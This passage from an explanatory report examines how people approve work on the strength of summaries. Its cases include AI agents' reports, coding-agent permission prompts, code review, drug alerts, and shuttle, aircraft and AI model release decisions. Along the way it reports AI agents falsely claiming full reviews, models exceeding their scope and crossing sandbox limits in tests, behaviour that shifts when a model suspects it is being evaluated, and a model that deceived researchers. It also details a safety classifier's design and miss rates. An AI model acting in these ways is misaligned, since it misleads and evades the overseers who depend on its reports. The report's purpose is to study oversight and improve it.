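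*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate, with a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents. In a smaller set classified by hand, the most common problem was a description of changes that the agent had not made. But the 1.7% comes from an automated score based on rough signs, such as whether the description was long enough for the size of the change, and the score found only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labeled sample. It would also miss a false claim about a test or a deployment. The 37% is therefore probably a better guide to how often a report contains an error, and the 1.7% to how often a description obviously doesn't fit the code.

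Reviewers accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. They may have noticed the mismatch, or those pull requests may have been unfinished.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents admit to incomplete work. They gave twelve models long review tasks with planted defects. One task was to decide whether to release a payments service. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it.

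| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

More than half of the claims of a full review would have been false even if every agent that opened all the files had made one. The honest agents missed the most defects, but they warned the reader that the review was incomplete. Delegating parts of the work to other agents led agents to open more files, but did not make them more honest about incomplete reviews.

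Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because easier ones did not reliably produce this behavior. That may explain why *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found much less of it with small pieces of code. Most of the 14 agent setups it tested never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. False reports may be most common on long, tedious tasks, which are also the hardest for an approver to check by hand.

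Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the records contradicted nine agent reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An approver can probably accept an agent's report that it did not finish, but should check a claim of completion against evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

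Some of this confirmation is easy to automate. Smyth and colleagues counted opened files from the agents' logs, without using a model's judgment, and a summary could print that count beside the agent's claim. More complicated claims need a more complicated check, such as Yang and colleagues' AI detector, which compares each claim with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, missing about one in eight, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same AI model found only 60% when given a general request to look for unfaithful claims.

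## Records of sign-off in working systems

Most experiments last about an hour, and the participants know that researchers are watching. Hospitals and software projects record sign-offs over months or years of ordinary work, but these records mostly show what people clicked. They much less often show what people looked at before clicking or whether the decision was right.

### Hospital alerts that doctors override

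When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, many hospital systems raise an alert, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in two years, although the system classed all of them as "very severe".

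An override can be the right decision, because the doctor may have chosen the drug combination deliberately and plan to monitor the patient. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 cases and judged only 7.3% of the alerts clinically relevant. It selected types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the figure is probably too low for alerts in general. With alerts like these, a 90% override rate doesn't show whether a doctor is dismissing every alert that matters or none of them.

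Estimates of the share of alert overrides that are inappropriate range from 3.2% to over 90% in O'Sullivan's review, so an average would mean little. A review for the US government, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, found that the share depends largely on the type of alert. Ray and Wilson (2026) found that researchers have no well-defined criteria for "alert fatigue", so it is also hard to say when a high override rate amounts to it.

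The alerts still seem worth having. The government review found moderately strong evidence that prescribing systems with alerts reduce medication errors, and weaker evidence that they prevent harm to patients. This fits the prescribing trial with medical students, who missed far fewer errors when the alerts were correct. But separate studies measured the benefits and the harms, so the net benefit is hard to estimate.

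Hospitals have tried to make alerts more useful by raising fewer of them or sorting them by severity. The government review found that improved or better-targeted systems were associated with fewer errors. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the system sorted alerts by severity, and 34% where it did not. However, the two hospitals may have differed in many other ways. The 100% rate could also mean that the system didn't let anyone override its most severe alerts, in which case the comparison would provide little evidence about attention.

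Studies on reducing alerts often measure only how many alerts remain. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024), also from Leuven, concerns false alarms that arise when a system checks for interactions over too long a period. Its outcome was the number of alerts per 100 prescriptions. Reducing that number is reasonable, but a hospital could also do so by removing useful alerts. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review assessed what happened to patients.

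### A 93% approval rate

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic worries that users become habituated to the requests, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

The 93% approval rate does not by itself show that users are rubber-stamping, because most of the requests may be sound. Like the two approvers who each approved 98 of 100 releases, users could be refusing every unsafe request or none. The rate implies that they approve some unsafe requests only if more than 7% of requests are unsafe. If 100 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe, users would be approving at least 30 of them, because they refuse only 70 requests in total.

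To find the real rate, someone would have to take a random sample of requests and judge independently which ones users should have refused. It would also help to know how long users take to decide and whether they behave differently when more is at stake. If they approved deleting a database as quickly and as often as a formatting change, that would be fairly good evidence of rubber-stamping. Comparing the same users' early and late decisions could show whether they become less careful. The analysis would have to account for users who tell the tool to always permit certain commands, since this removes some routine requests from the count.

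### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

Anthropic's response is an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier handles most approvals. If people approve nearly everything without looking, the prompts waste their time, protect them very little, and make the few important requests harder to notice. Repetition doesn't make a classifier less accurate, and its developers can measure its error rates on a fixed set of cases.

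The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without the classifier's approval, since users can review and undo those edits. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands and contacting websites. A quick filter, which Anthropic instructs to err toward blocking, examines each of these actions, and a slower step that reasons about the case examines whatever the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent has to look for a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the system stops and asks the user.

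| Test | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions let through (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data let through (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower step removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

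The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that a user wrongly approved and nobody noticed. Those actions may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

The 17% is not fairly comparable to the 55% of unsafe requests that volunteers approved from a short description in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Most of Anthropic's cases involve an overeager agent, while the experiment used malicious instructions. A fair comparison would have people and the classifier judge the same actions.

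Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission requests, but arguably a step backward for people who check every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. This seems right, but users may struggle to tell which group they are in, since a careful user and a careless one could both approve 93% of requests.

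Even with a good classifier, the user can't use the remaining approvals to catch actions it wrongly allowed, because the user sees only actions it has repeatedly blocked. As in the fact-checking experiments, someone would have to check a random sample of the allowed actions to find these errors.

### Reviewing tests that run automatically

A software test can pass because it is badly written, so teams have reason to review test code as well as the code it tests. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether people review tests less once a tool runs them automatically. They studied six large open-source projects that adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests on every proposed change. For each project, they compared the 12 months before adoption with the 12 months after, excluding the 15 days on either side of the adoption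 date. They measured how many changed test files received reviewer comments and how many comments each file received.

According to the study's abstract, both measures reached a median of zero after adoption. This is true of much of the data but overstates the change, because the medians in three of the projects (Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow) were already at or near zero before adoption. Only Pandas and Spark showed clear falls.

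The researchers also measured how likely reviewers were to comment on ordinary code relative to test code. Across all six projects, this did not change significantly at adoption, but it shifted significantly toward ordinary code when they excluded VSCode. They had good reason to treat VSCode as unusual, since only 236 of its 24,796 review comments concerned test files, but a result that depends on leaving out one of six projects is fairly weak.

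Reviewers may have come to trust tests that they could see passing, which would be automation bias. But the study had no comparison group of projects that did not adopt GitHub Actions, so anything else that changed in Pandas and Spark around the same time could explain the falls. Many projects also ran tests through other services before switching to GitHub Actions, so the adoption date may mark a change of tool rather than the start of automated testing. The new tool may also have caught formatting errors and broken tests, leaving reviewers less to comment on even if they read just as carefully.

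In a sample of 770 comments on test code, only about 40 pointed out defects. Two thirds of those came from before adoption, but the overall mix of topics did not change significantly, so the content of the comments doesn't settle the question.

### Reviews of AI-written code

Similar problems arise when researchers use review records to study whether people become less careful with AI-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. These rates are low because many reviews contain only comments. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews.

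Yu and colleagues think this looks more like habituation than justified trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. But reviewers comment mainly to object or ask questions, so comments are a poor measure of how closely they inspect the code. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also approve more of it and comment less. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation. Approvals of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, which makes it less likely that reviewers were becoming more lenient in general. But that finding is equally consistent with habituation and with improved AI-written code.

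A follow-up on the same reviewers somewhat weakens the case for habituation. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured how varied, technical and actionable the comments were. Reviewers left fewer comments as they gained experience, but the comments showed no consistent decline on these measures.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite trend. In its sample, the share of merged AI-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. Both findings can be true, because projects may have started to require human review while experienced reviewers became quicker to approve.

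Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse if analysts make different but equally defensible choices. For example, the only person who examines an AI-written change is often the developer who asked the agent to write it. AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes. That figure alone doesn't show that AI-written changes get less review than human-written ones. In projects that had both kinds of change, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. About 26% of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.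 The study treats a change without comments as unreviewed, so it misses anyone who read the code carefully and approved it without commenting.

### A company that doubled its output

The best long-term record comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double code changes per engineer using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then, the total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

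The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. For every 100 changes before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65 even though the share fell. Reviewers were doing more work than before but couldn't keep up, and the number of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

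He and colleagues found no clear sign of extra rework. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. AI-written changes went through no more rounds of review than others, and their authors were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones. This is probably the best evidence for automating routine approvals, since a large cut in human review coverage did no obvious harm.

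The measures are rough, though. They miss defects nobody has noticed, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers may also have used AI mostly for safer changes. If human review matters mainly because it occasionally stops a disaster, losing it would barely change how often developers undo changes. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### What reviewers say they would accept

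Reviewers describe themselves as warier than these records might suggest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 software practitioners how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if all automated tests had passed.

| Type of change | Would accept if human-written | Would accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
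| Restructuring meant to leave behavior unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was largest for restructuring, where tests are least conclusive because a change can alter behavior that no test covers. Few respondents would rely on passed tests for security-sensitive code, whoever wrote it, so most evidently understood that a pass is limited evidence.

The researchers treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came after the one about human-written changes, and it asked specifically about further *human* explanation, which may have made respondents more cautious. The survey also relies on what people say they would do, and a reviewer with a long queue may approve a change that she would question in a survey. More than three quarters of respondents reported having more changes to review since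 AI-written ones became common.

### Claims denied in bulk

A record can show that a sign-off was only nominal. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a computer system to find claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

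Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. However, a patient whose claim is rejected may still have to pay for the treatment.

Many of the denials could have been correct, because a simple rule can work well. But if the doctors did average 1.2 seconds per claim, their signatures can't have added much. At that rate, they could have examined only 1% of the claims for two minutes each, even if they spent no time on the rest. A long review time doesn't prove that a reviewer examined the claim, but a short enough one rules out a real examination.

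### What the law asks of human oversight

The British data-protection regulator's draft guidance, described earlier, and European data-protection guidelines from 2018 both distinguish meaningful review from nominal review mainly by whether the reviewer has real influence. Under the European guidelines, a decision still counts as fully automated if a person routinely applies the automated result without any influence on it. These rules do not govern an American insurer, but signing denials in batches after about a second each would be hard to defend under them.

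Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, so it doesn't apply to most software releases or coding agents. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

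Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Critics consider awareness a weak remedy for automation bias. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that a system's design and the conditions of its use also cause the bias, and that the Act does too little about them. The experiments described earlier mostly support their argument, since neither the reminders in the simulated cockpit nor the doctors' AI training prevented the bias.

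Awareness does help, since teaching the cockpit students about such errors made them follow fewer false instructions. It is also only one of several requirements in Article 14, and the power to override or stop a system matters more than awareness if the overseer has time to use it. But the article sets no limit on how many of a system's errors an overseer may miss, so a company could train its staff, document the training and never find out whether they catch errors.

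For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act goes further and generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An inspector can verify from the records that two people confirmed the match, but will find it harder to verify that they did so separately. This matters because a second person who just trusts the first adds little protection.

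## Launch and release decisions made on summaries

After a fatal accident, investigators can recover the slides, emails and recordings behind a decision, which is much more than everyday sign-off records contain. They can then trace how a finding changed as it passed from the engineers who produced it to the manager who acted on it.

### Columbia's foam strike

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the days in between.

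Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The tests behind Crater used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers thought the foam could be 640 times that size, and investigators later settled on 400 times. Crater predicted that the foam would go all the way through the tiles, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry.

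The engineers discounted this result because Crater does not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile and had overestimated the damage in the tests with small projectiles. But a formula that overestimates the damage from small debris may not do so for debris hundreds of times larger.

The foam had actually punctured the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material. The formula for that material was based on tests with small pieces of ice, and it predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the analysts' scenarios, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. They judged that it would not penetrate at that angle because foam is less dense than ice, and they did no further analysis of the edge.

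The table follows the finding from the formula to the official record.

| Stage | What it conveyed |
|---|---|
| Crater's output | A hole deeper than the tiles |
| Engineers' conclusion | No danger to the flight found, but great uncertainty about where the foam hit and whether Crater applied |
| Engineers' slide | A title about "conservatism", with the 640-fold difference at the bottom |
| Spoken summary for the mission's managers | No danger seen "yet", and "a lot of uncertainty" |
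| The chair's restatement | No danger, only repairs after landing |
| Official minutes | Nothing about the foam |

The slide, now a famous example of bad design, was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, proposed "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. He noted that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times with very different meanings, once to describe the 640-fold difference.

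But the slide probably had little direct effect on the decision. The engineers showed it on 24 January in a 40-minute briefing to Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room. An hour later, McCormack gave the mission's managers a three-minute spoken summary without the slides. By then, managers had already decided not to ask the military for pictures of the wing, and a flight director had told the crew there was "absolutely no concern for entry". A better title might have changed what McCormack passed on, but the managers had already made up their minds and would have had to change them.

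Linda Ham, who chaired the managers' meeting, also had a reason to hope the foam was harmless. She was due to help manage the next launch, and NASA's rules would have delayed it if the foam had turned out to be a serious problem.

The engineers themselves reported no danger to the flight, so the managers did not water down a warning. But the engineers' uncertainty got lost, along with their request for the pictures that could have reduced it. Managers would pursue the request only if there was a "mandatory" need, which the engineers could not demonstrate without the pictures. The engineers considered adding a slide about the request but decided against it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. Counting "unknown" as a pass on a sign-off page would be equivalent.

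An engineer at another NASA center simulated landings with two flat tires, which foam damage might have caused. He sent his favorable results to a wide group of colleagues, but the worst ones only to his managers and a few engineers. Even if every result he sent to the wider group was correct, the selection could have made them too optimistic.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. A contractor had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

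The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet "missed the key dangers", according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks from later modifications, including the one for midair refueling.

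Thirty years of flying is evidence against a common danger, but much weaker evidence against a rare one. The assumption also changed the purpose of the work. If everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, writing its safety case means documenting that belief, and an unresolved hazard looks like unfinished paperwork instead of a possible cause of a fire.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists related faults that Haddon-Cave found in safety cases generally. Authors wrote them to reach the answer their client wanted, auditors examined the process and not the product, and the finished documents went unused. Confirming that every form is complete gives an auditor little evidence about the safety of the aircraft.

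Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains that Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that would be succinct, easy to understand and written in-house. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that he had also recommended discouraging the ubiquitous use of PowerPoint. The Columbia investigators disliked PowerPoint too, but their reason was that NASA was using slides in place of full technical papers.

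One inquiry therefore criticized too much documentation and the other too little. These criticisms are compatible, since an approver can use a short summary that points to a proper analysis. But changing the documents' length would not have helped much while the people involved were already sure of the answer.

### The launches that nobody investigates

The loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows what can go wrong when people study only the failures. Before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. They compared the temperatures of only the earlier flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. The seals had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the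 20 at 66°F or above.

Accident inquiries have the same problem, because they don't cover launches that go well. If 90% of all launch briefings put the main caveat at the bottom of a slide, then about 90% of the briefings before accidents will too, even if the layout makes no difference. To find out whether the layout matters, someone would have to examine the slides for safe flights too.

Some weak summaries are followed by safe flights. Foam had also come off the tank on a flight in October 2002, and managers approved the next flight, which returned safely, with a rationale that Ham later called "lousy" in an email. If Columbia had returned safely too, few people outside NASA would have heard of the rationale or the slide.

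The inquiries are still good evidence that somebody had the relevant information, and of where it was lost. They can't show how often such omissions do harm, or whether a better slide would have saved the crew. Hindsight may also have affected participants' memories. Engineers said after the accident that managers had focused on the answer rather than the uncertainty, but by then everyone knew how serious the danger had been.

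### How AI developers condense their safety tests

An AI company must similarly condense many tests when it decides whether to release a model. Anthropic publishes a "system card" for each major model, which describes the tests and opens with an executive summary. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates as "low" the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The summary refers readers to the separate *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons behind the rating. Anthropic published that report in August, the month before Opus 5.5 came out.

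The argument about misalignment in the August report runs to more than fifty pages and has eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the current models were trained, and the alignment tests. Each supporting claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are at least partly independent. Bowkis and colleagues describe the difficulty that arises when evidence is correlated.

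The report also lists reasons the assessment could be wrong, which an approver who reads only "low" would not see. For example, models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, or might recognize more often that they are being tested.

Even the meaning of a "low" risk rating depends on the earlier ratings. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally rated alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its main text. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". In the summary for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Someone who read only the summaries, and read the first one before its correction, would have seen "low" both times and missed the change.

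One of these incidents came from an outside test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organizations. The setup differed from ordinary use, so the 21% does not estimate how often customers would see such behavior, but it was a reason to be less sure of "very low".

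Outside review also exposed a gap in one of Anthropic's checks. The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

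Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Approvers also need to know what an outside reviewer examined. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The evaluation covered the model's ability to do AI research, not its alignment. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at AI research tasks with verifiable results. Writing "externally reviewed by METR" on a release page would be accurate but could easily give an approver false reassurance about alignment.

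The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. An AI model may well spot errors that people miss, but Claude is connected to the models under assessment, so its approval shouldn't count as an independent signature.

### Two figures about Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2 is a useful example because two of its test results seem to conflict. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. In one test, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

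The AISI separately tested a pre-release version. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The 3.1% rate is encouraging because it is less than a tenth of Mythos 5's. But Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would cross limits in ordinary use. Its precision also depends on the number of scenarios. If the model crossed the limits in 1 of 32, the true rate could be as high as 16%, but if it did so in 31 of 1,000, the true rate is probably no more than about 4.4%.

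The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it concluded that it was in one or behaved differently as a result. The suspicion was also correct, since these were tests. How often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary work matters more. If it were suspicious 96% of the time there too, its behavior when suspicious would be a fairly good guide to its behavior in use.

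The two figures come from different tests and partly different versions of the model, so nobody can simply combine them. But suppose, for illustration, that the model was also suspicious in 96% of the sandbox scenarios. Let a be the rate at which it crosses the limits when it suspects a test, and b the rate when it does not. Then

0.96a + 0.04b = 0.031

If suspicion makes no difference, the rates with and without suspicion (a and b) are both 3.1%. If the model never crosses the limits when it is suspicious, b is 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. The same overall result could therefore come from a model that behaves almost perfectly when unsuspecting or from one that behaves terribly. If the model were suspicious in only half of the scenarios, b could be at most 6.2%. The high rate of suspicion thus makes it unclear what the 3.1% shows about unsuspecting behavior, but is not itself evidence that this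 behavior is bad.

A third figure bears more directly on whether suspicion affects the model's behavior. In Anthropic's automated audits, reviewers with access to the model's internal states found signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this "shape a substantive choice" in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

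A model that suspects its situation is not real could behave either better or worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to real systems. A model that thinks nothing is real may be more willing to cross limits. If suspicion has this effect on Mythos 5.2, the model would cross limits in fewer than 3.1% of the cases where it suspects nothing.

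Comparing models also doesn't settle whether suspicion explains the low rate of sandbox crossings. Mythos 5.2 showed more signs of acting on suspicion than Opus 5.5, yet the two crossed the sandbox limits almost equally often. This doesn't support that explanation, but two models on two different tests are very little evidence. Better training could explain most of the improvement since Mythos 5.

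According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the model's suspicion makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. The company could learn more by repeating the sandbox scenarios while suppressing the internal signals of suspicion, and by comparing the results with records of real use. The "low" rating may still be right, because it also depends on other evidence and on safeguards that would limit any damage.

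The rating matters to far more people than the few with access to Mythos, because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new system card may not fully explain the rating, since it tracks alignment risk as a "delta", or change from an earlier assessment, according to the section headings in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

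### A model that OpenAI did not release

After a review in September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

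The review changed the decision, which is good evidence that it was not a formality. OpenAI also gave up something valuable, because it expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The decision may have been easier because GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month, so customers already had a new model to use. The company also seems to have asked whether the model met a standard for release, whereas NASA's engineers had to show that Columbia was in danger.

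One refusal doesn't show how many unsafe models the same review would approve. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were visible in the tests, and a model that hid similar behavior whenever it suspected it was being tested would be much harder to catch. Nobody can know how much harm Astra would have done, since it never reached the public. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's brief explanation and press reports, so they can't judge whether the people who made the decision examined the evidence themselves or relied on a summary that happened to be alarming enough to stop the release.

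## Writing a sign-off page and testing whether it works

The invented software release is simple enough to show what a better summary could look like. Its team planned 1,000 checks, 40 did not run, and all five failures were among the ten checks on access permissions. The first version of the sign-off page is one line:

> 99.5% of checks passed.

The second version describes the same results, with some further invented details.

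| Part | Text on the page |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Approve or refuse sending release 4.2 to all customers on Thursday. Refusing delays it by about two days. |
| Rule that applies | "Only current members of a team may open its files." |
| Failed | 5 of 10 access permission checks. In each, a former team member could still open the team's files. |
| If the release is wrong | Former members could read and copy private files. We can withdraw the release within an hour but cannot recover copied files. |
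| Not run, result unknown | 40 of 1,000 planned checks: 28 on file imports and 12 on password resets. The test server timed out. |
| Not covered | Known gaps include accounts shared by several users and access changes made while a file is open. In the past two years, the checks missed 6 of 30 known serious defects. |
| Passed | The other 5 permission checks and all 950 checks that ran in other areas. |
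| Evidence | Logs of the five failures, the list of 40 checks, and a test account for repeating the failures. |

Most approvers would refuse this release after reading the second page. A rule that automatically blocked any release with a failed permission check would be more reliable, because it would not depend on anyone reading the page. The page is more useful when the decision is less obvious. If all ten permission checks had passed, the approver would still have to decide whether to go ahead without the 40 missing results or any test of shared accounts. The one-line version would give her no reason to think about either.

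### The evidence for each choice

The page gives counts because the overall percentage hid the cluster of permission failures. It puts the most harmful problem near the top because code reviewers tended to find the bug in the first file and miss the one in the last. The missing checks have their own line partly because of the prescribing trial with medical students, although the trial supports this only indirectly.

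The page has a line on coverage because most of the defects that survive good checks can lie outside what the checks cover. A comment about a neglected kind of bug also helped code reviewers find another bug of that kind. But radiologists did badly with a list of five possible diagnoses, perhaps because they assumed it was complete, so the page says the known gaps "include" these two.

The word-for-word quotation of the rule and the statement of consequences come from a display that Hossain and colleagues tested on people approving AI agents' actions. The display did better than a full log, but the difference could be due to chance.

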